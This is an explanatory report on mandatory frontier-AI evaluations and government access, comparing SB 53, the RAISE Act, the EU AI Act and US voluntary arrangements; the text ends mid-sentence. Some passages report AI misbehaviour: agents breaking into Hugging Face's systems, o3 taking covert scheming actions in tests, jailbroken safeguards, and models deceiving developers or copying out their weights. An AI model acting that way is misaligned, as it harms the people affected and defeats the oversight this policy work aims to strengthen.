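# Mandatory evaluations of frontier AI and government visibility into its development: what they can and cannot achieve

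## What model evaluations and government visibility are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. The group changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 among the frontier models of March 2025, and newer models have since passed all three. To account for such changes, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. Lawmakers often use the computing power that goes into training instead, because they tend to prefer a number they can check in advance. A since-rescinded executive order by President Biden set its first reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024,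 *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*).

Many governments, researchers and AI companies now favour two measures for frontier AI models. One is to require evaluations, which are structured tests of a model, or of the company behind it, for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The other is government visibility, which means letting officials learn about unreleased models, training plans, internal use and incidents that would otherwise stay inside the company. Both measures respond to a lack of information outside the companies. In 2024, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Kolt and colleagues argue that policymakers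 cannot work out what regulation of a technology should aim at if they cannot see how it is designed and used.

### From training run to release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts technical safeguards by five stages of a model's life: training data curation, training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. Questions about government require dividing deployment into internal use and offering the model to others, because a company can use a model internally before it offers it to anyone else, and may never offer it at all.

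A company planning a new model has nothing to test yet, but it can already report the computing power it intends to use, the data, the architecture and the training objectives. It can also make forecasts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers who plan to publish a model estimate, before development begins, how much more dangerous it would be if someone removed its safeguards.

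During training, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model that evaluators can test. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, though still as part of preparing for a release. Testing at this stage can reveal problems while the developer can still change the training, but later training may alter the result.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or help with research. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the internal version often has a different configuration from the public one and privileged access to company systems. Outsiders have almost no way of noticing internal use, because it does not generate the user complaints, press coverage, academic tests and interest from competitors that a public product does. Most legal duties also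 apply only once a model is released. Commercial and strategic incentives may lead companies to keep more of their systems for internal use alone, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025).

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no public release involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the case to argue that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks, since this one arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for covert behaviour, has an interest in that conclusion because it offers earlier testing as an alternative, but its point about timing still holds.

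At release, the developer runs its last evaluations, adds safeguards and publishes some account of the results. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can later patch or withdraw it. If it publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, anyone can run and modify a copy, and the developer cannot recall it, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses. A decision to withhold an open-weight model can therefore rest only on tests done before release. Monitoring and incident reports continue after release for both hosted and open-weight models.

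### Four kinds of evaluation

Different kinds of evaluation measure different things. The best known, the dangerous-capability evaluation, measures what a model can do. In 2024 the US and UK safety institutes, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of apprentice-level ones. It scored below human experts on biology research questions, but beat them in some instances when given bioinformatics tools.

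That exception matters because the same model looked weaker or stronger than an expert depending partly on what the testers gave it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's full ability, which includes better prompts, tools, extra training and more computing time. So a capability score is best read as the minimum a model can do.

A model that can do something harmful may never do it unprompted, so separate tests measure what a model tends to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that capability tests identify what harm is possible, while tests of tendency, or propensity, help estimate how likely it is. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a propensity test that OpenAI ran with Apollo. The researchers put models in simulated situations and counted covert actions, which they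 defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13% of cases, and in 0.4% after the researchers had trained it to read and reason about rules against scheming. They cautioned that some of the improvement might come from the model getting better at recognising a test. This is less of a concern for capability tests, because completing a hard task shows that the model can do it.

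Evaluators also test a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, by trying to get past them. In the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat the safeguards) drew out answers that should have been blocked. Contestants in a public competition found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites as a sign of how immature the field is. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that companies should test models both with and without safeguards, because either result alone is misleading. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still know a great deal about them, and a regulator who sees only the refusals will not learn how much dangerous knowledge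 the model could reveal if its safeguards failed.

Finally, an evaluator can examine the developer. The same model may be safe in a company that monitors every internal use and risky in one that does not, and testing the model alone cannot reveal the difference. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. A narrower approach is to check a developer's own argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, then published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

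### How a government comes to know anything

A company can run all of these tests without sharing the results with a government. Governments get information through particular channels, each of which provides something the others tend to miss.

Only notice of training concerns a model that does not yet exist. It lets officials prepare before the model is in use, for example by hiring biologists for a test. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing these details only with government, because competitors could profit from them.

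A safety report explains which dangers the developer considered, what it tested and why it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders could not reconstruct this reasoning from the model. But the developer chooses what to include, so Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a foundation that still needs verification, an approach they call "trust but verify".

A government with access to a model can run its own tests, including some that draw on secret knowledge. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers cannot replace government reviews because they lack security clearances. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, "black-box" access,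 an evaluator can send prompts and read answers, with minimal background information. The middle level, "grey-box" access, comes with substantial information. The highest, "white-box" access, opens up the model's internal workings and comes with comprehensive information. New York's state-run testing centre will have more than 80 scientists and a share of a $500 million computing partnership, but it has no special access to models and can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

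Incident reports reveal failures that testers didn't think to look for. They are most useful when they include near misses, which have no victims to report them. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

An audit compares what a company claims with what it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it as rigorous third-party evaluation against relevant standards and verification of the developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. If a company's safety report says it monitors all its internal agents, an auditor can look for any it misses.

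Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with continuing access to models, staff and records, so they can follow a problem as it develops and learn about things they would not have known to ask for. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for going beyond published reports because some of the relevant evidence would help malicious actors or competitors, so someone trustworthy has to see it on the public's behalf.

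The label also covers weaker arrangements. In November, OpenAI signed up four organisations as "embedded assessors", with access to items such as checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The evaluators at both companies are private bodies, so a government learns only what they publish unless a law or contract gives it more.

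Whistleblowers can expose what a company has decided to conceal, or a dispute among staff that never reached a report. No other source of information works against the developer's wishes in quite this way, and whistleblowers may face retaliation. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that after OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, one of them said they believed it was because the three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. This is only one side's account, but it shows why proposals that are otherwise about models often include legal protection for employees.

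### Testing, telling and obeying

People who call for "mandatory AI testing" often conflate three duties. A duty to test requires a developer to evaluate its model or let someone else do so. A duty to tell requires it to report plans, results or incidents to the government. A duty to obey requires it to change the model or hold it back if officials object. The duty to obey rests on blocking power, which is the authority to forbid or halt a model's training, internal use or release.

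Two American texts from 2026 represent opposite extremes. President Trump's executive order of 2 June directs agencies to create a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order imposes none of the three duties on developers and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced in November, would impose all three. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer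 could go ahead, according to MeriTalk.

A "modest" measure requires developers to test their models and disclose what they find, but lets them decide whether to release. The line between modest and stronger measures is not always clear. Anthropic's draft federal bill consists mostly of duties to test, publish and report, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a narrow clause that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from certain causes such as a cyberattack. Under a modest regime, officials can still apply existing law to what they learn. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

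### Four positions and five questions

Supporters of the modest measures see them as the right first step. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend California's disclosure law by arguing that it produces the evidence later policy will need, and they say it should not be the final step.

Opponents consider new mandates unnecessary or harmful. Trump has repeatedly argued that regulation would hold back American competitiveness, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector*. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe a libertarian version of this opposition, which holds that government should enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards.

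Others doubt that testing and reporting will be enough if progress accelerates, especially through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build more capable ones with little human involvement. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide to do so.

A fourth group wants evaluations to come with the power to block models from the start. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious proposals of this kind before Congress by December 2026. Senate negotiators had been working on another, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

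Five questions divide these camps:

1. How much can an evaluation establish, especially about dangers that it fails to find?
2. How much can a government see before release, when the riskiest use may be internal?
3. Do findings change what developers and officials do? Even embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes.
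4. What can national rules achieve against open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and against models that foreign companies build?
5. If AI progress speeds up, will there be time to test a model, report the result and act on it before the next one arrives?

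## What laws and agreements require today

As of December 2026, the binding rules on frontier models come from the European Union and a few American states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US federal government and Britain rely on voluntary arrangements. The table compares the main rules, except for Illinois' SB 315. That law's distinctive feature is an annual independent audit from 2028.

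| Rule | Who is covered | Testing | Reports | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Whatever the developer's own framework sets out | Summary of results at release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; regular summaries of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
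| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers, on similar thresholds | Whatever the developer's own framework sets out | Incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market, presumptively above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Evaluations, including adversarial testing | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; serious incidents "without undue delay" | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
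| US executive order of June 2026 | Volunteers whose models have advanced cyber capabilities | Classified government cyber tests | None required | NSA and other agencies | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Company controls, which an outside auditor assesses | None to government | Auditor and a board committee | None |
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | Companies that agree to take part | Government tests, often before release | None required by law | CAISI or UK AISI | None |

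### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (legal text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by doing much of the training after the first run. Most of the heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

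The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Dangerous information doesn't count if people could find much the same information from a source other than an AI model.

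SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The law does not list tests that the developer must run. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to outside assessment, but the law does not require the developer to hire an assessor. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law.

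This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it also rewards vagueness, because a company that commits to less has less to comply with. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

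A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved, by the time it offers a new model to others. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule". The public cannot obtain them through a records request. Because the developer does the assessments itself, officials learn from the summaries only about risks the company looked for.

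A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could therefore steal the weights of a company's best model, and this duty would not apply unless someone was hurt as a result. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues say California still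 needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer with other duties who comes across a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

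Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold for large developers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Frontier developers below the threshold must still publish basic information about their models and report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

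The act also does not give the Office of Emergency Services power to inspect a model or run its own tests. Verification therefore depends mostly on officials reading the reports closely, employees coming forward, and the Attorney General being willing to sue.

From January 2027, the Office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the law's definitions still cover frontier AI. The state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. But Congress could remove the state's requirements without replacing them with anything as strong. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026).

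### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks, and they must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. California normally allows 15 days. New York is also setting up an office to oversee these duties inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

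Illinois' SB 315 also requires an independent audit every year starting in 2028, which neither of the other two states does. Whether an audit catches a company that quietly falls short of its own framework depends on who the auditor is and what the auditor can see.

Two California bills deal with that problem. SB 813, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers that obtained certification. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, began as a register that AI auditors would have to join, with a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Both designs regulate or organise the people who check AI systems but don't require developers to submit to a check, so they would matter most alongside a law like Illinois' that creates demand for audits.

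### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws and has stronger enforcement. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its duties apply to models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so this notice can arrive before training ends. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

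The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show its compliance with the law by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for this.

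The Code comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring outside tests before release. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations have the skills for this work.

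The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms, such as damage to health. They must also report the theft of a model's weights, or a model copying itself out of the company's systems, within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. California would not require a report of either event on those facts alone.

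The general-purpose model rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model for that purpose, including its source code. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is a form of blocking power that applies only after the model has reached the market.

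Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times the most California could seek for one violation.

### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government about their plans to train very large models, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal reporting duty has replaced it.

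Only testing by agreement remained. During the Biden administration, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. According to EY, the Trump administration announced more voluntary agreements for pre-release access on 5 May 2026, with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The agreements let government scientists test models early, but the law does not require any company to sign one.

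They also give the public no right to the findings. In June, White House officials told CAISI to take down the May announcement and to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models internally.

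The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026, tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Cyber capability is the only criterion, so a model that was very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order if it were mediocre at hacking.

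Participating developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and helps choose those partners. News reports often describe this period as 30 days before public release, but public release would come after the trusted partners get the model. Earlier drafts of the order set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

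The order's disclaimer about licensing only prevents agencies from using the section on frontier models to create a licensing requirement. Congress can still create one by law.

Agencies met the 1 August deadline for finishing the framework that puts the order into practice. Three days later, they briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that several of those companies hadn't seen the details before that day. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, and pointed out that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a programme without knowing its terms.

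CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, so outsiders could not tell what standards the government applied. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders cannot check what the reviewers concluded.

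The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report based on three sources, says that open-source models are exempt and that a company's own employees face limits on using a model during the 30-day review. This is a second-hand account of a secret document, so it deserves some caution. If the report is right about the limits on employees, a voluntary scheme restricts internal deployment in a way that SB 53 does not.

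The most recent federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

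Each signatory commits to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to check again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The monitoring must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

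The accord's text goes further than SB 53 by explicitly covering the training period and committing companies to an outside check. But Trump described it as "morally binding," and it has little enforcement beyond that moral obligation. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties or supervising agency and does not require companies to publish their audits. It also doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor, so a company may choose and pay its own. It doesn't specify what a board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem.

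On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set dates for carrying out the accord (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. The first real test of the accord will be what the auditors can see, which can't happen before 2027.

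### Voluntary access in Britain

UK AISI also depends on companies' consent. It tests models from the leading developers, in some cases before release, but no British law lets it demand a model, and a company that refuses faces no penalty, so companies decide which models it sees and when. It has published findings on some of the models it has tested, which outsiders can compare with the developers' own reports. The arrangement has worked partly because developers find the tests useful, and it is unclear whether they would keep cooperating if a result threatened an important release.

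### What no rule yet requires

Developers in the United States, Britain and the EU don't need government permission to release a frontier model, though the European Commission can order a model off the market. Several bills before Congress would require American developers to get permission first.

No American law makes a developer give officials an unreleased model to test. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require documents about models. The June order gives officials access to some models, but only if the developer agrees. A company could therefore legally keep a worrying model from government testers, provided it followed its own framework and filed the reports state laws require.

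None of these laws sets a standard test or a result that a model must achieve, and the American ones set no minimum for elicitation. One company could spend weeks on elicitation and another an afternoon, with equally dangerous models, and both might comply. The EU Code calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art methods, which narrows the gap, but evaluators still disagree about what those methods are.

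The largest omission is that neither California's law nor the accord requires anyone outside the company to examine a model before internal deployment, when the company's staff or AI agents start using it. California asks for summaries of whatever assessments a large developer has made, and the accord includes a promise of monitoring during training. No law requires embedded evaluators, who would be best placed to examine models at that stage. Since Biden's order ended, American developers have also had no federal duty to disclose that they are about to train a more powerful model.

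## The case for mandatory evaluations and government access

Supporters of mandatory evaluations and government access want to close gaps in current rules, and their idea is gaining support. On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state require independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, and that about three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced models.

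Supporters argue that developers know far more about their models than governments do, and decide how much to share. Tests and reports would give officials better evidence, which would be useful whether the danger turned out to be large or small. Supporters also argue that governments have to start building the institutions that do this work before they are sure they need them, because building them takes years. They add that the cost is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

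People who accept all of this still disagree about how far to go. Kolt and colleagues write mainly about reporting, which they think developers could begin voluntarily. Winter and Bullock want reporting duties followed by audits, but oppose a licensing system. Sexton (2026) goes much further in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, and wants the government to keep any model that fails its review off the market.

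### What developers know and governments don't

A developer sees how its model behaves during training, which safeguards failed and what worries its staff, while officials mostly see what the company publishes. Until recently, governments learned about a new frontier model only when the company announced it or chose to tell them beforehand, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

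This can leave lawmakers regulating the wrong thing. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models that now cause most of the concern. They contrast AI with aviation, where regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products before judging their effect on consumers and markets.

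The case for reporting has three parts. Reports would make everyone involved more aware of the risks. They would also put pressure on careless developers, because a company that knows outsiders will see its test results has more to lose from rushing. And they would let policymakers respond to the dangers governments are best placed to handle. If a report showed that a model had new biological capabilities, for example, national security experts could propose further tests that the developer would not have thought of or could not run.

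Bommasani and colleagues support the argument with history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed uncertainty. Similarly, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the oil industry told the public that the science was unsettled. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company with private knowledge of a risk and a product to sell has a reason to keep quiet, so someone independent should check what it says. They don't claim that AI companies have the same motives as the tobacco and oil companies.

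The comparison is imperfect because secrecy explains only part of why governments were slow to act on smoking and climate change. Independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and academic climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's, so governments already had a good deal of evidence. But outsiders could study smokers and the atmosphere without a company's permission. They need the developer's permission to study an unreleased AI model, so a developer that wanted to hide a risk would probably find it easier than a tobacco company did.

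### Why not rely on voluntary disclosure?

AI companies already publish a lot about safety, and some publish more than the law requires. Supporters of a mandate object that the companies choose what to disclose. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's new law on AI auditors, says that the state can't expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

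Even an honest company has reasons to hold back information. Kolt and colleagues note that reporting an accident can damage a company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits or give away commercial secrets. A company that reports its failures also looks worse than a competitor that had the same failures and said nothing. To encourage reporting without a law, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could receive other companies' safety information only if they contributed their own, or pay a deposit that they would get back gradually for taking part in good faith. These incentives might work on companies that already want to cooperate. A company with something serious to hide would stay out, and a mandate is the only one of these options that would reach it.

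Under the current American arrangement, Sexton writes, a developer can also withdraw from government testing at any time. Winter and Bullock illustrate how much depends on a company's judgement with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

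Requiring developers to report test results can backfire if they aren't also required to test. Kolt and colleagues warn that it might discourage some developers from testing rigorously, since a company can't be made to disclose a danger it never looked for. This is a good reason to require both. Kolt and colleagues also suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report and penalising those that misreport.

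### The evidence dilemma

It is hard to know when to regulate AI. Bommasani and colleagues describe the problem as an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If governments act on the limited evidence they have now, their rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave them unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

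Both mistakes have happened before. Winter and Bullock mention a 1992 American law on home audio taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They also discuss SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments and later training, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but a cost threshold written into law would still have missed an important model almost immediately.

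Internet security is an example of waiting too long to act. Researchers were writing about computer security weaknesses in the 1970s, when the network served a small and trusted group. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant only to count connected machines, and it compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers kept responding to individual incidents while the insecure underlying design spread, until it was too late to fix.

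Supporters see testing and reporting as a way around the dilemma because a government can require both before deciding how dangerous AI is. Officials can make a company test whether its model helps with biological weapons without first deciding whether such help is likely, then use the results when writing any later rule. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's SB 53 on this basis. Companies know the technology best, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Ziosi and colleagues think such oversight has become more urgent since the law passed, because models have begun to do things that used to be hypothetical, such as breaking into outside databases.

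SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims, since it gives officials no power to inspect a model. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and mandatory government access would provide part of one. Several people involved in their report have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers and a co-lead of the earlier California report, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI, and another of the writers works for the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its argument wrong, but an approach that begins by trusting companies deserves some scrutiny when its advocates go on to work for them.

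Gathering evidence doesn't fully avoid the dilemma, because a reporting law still has to define whom it covers, and that definition can become outdated as easily as any other. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, because agencies can usually do this faster than legislatures can amend a law.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". It means avoiding heavy regulation for now while building up the government's ability to regulate well if it ever has to. They rest it on four assumptions:

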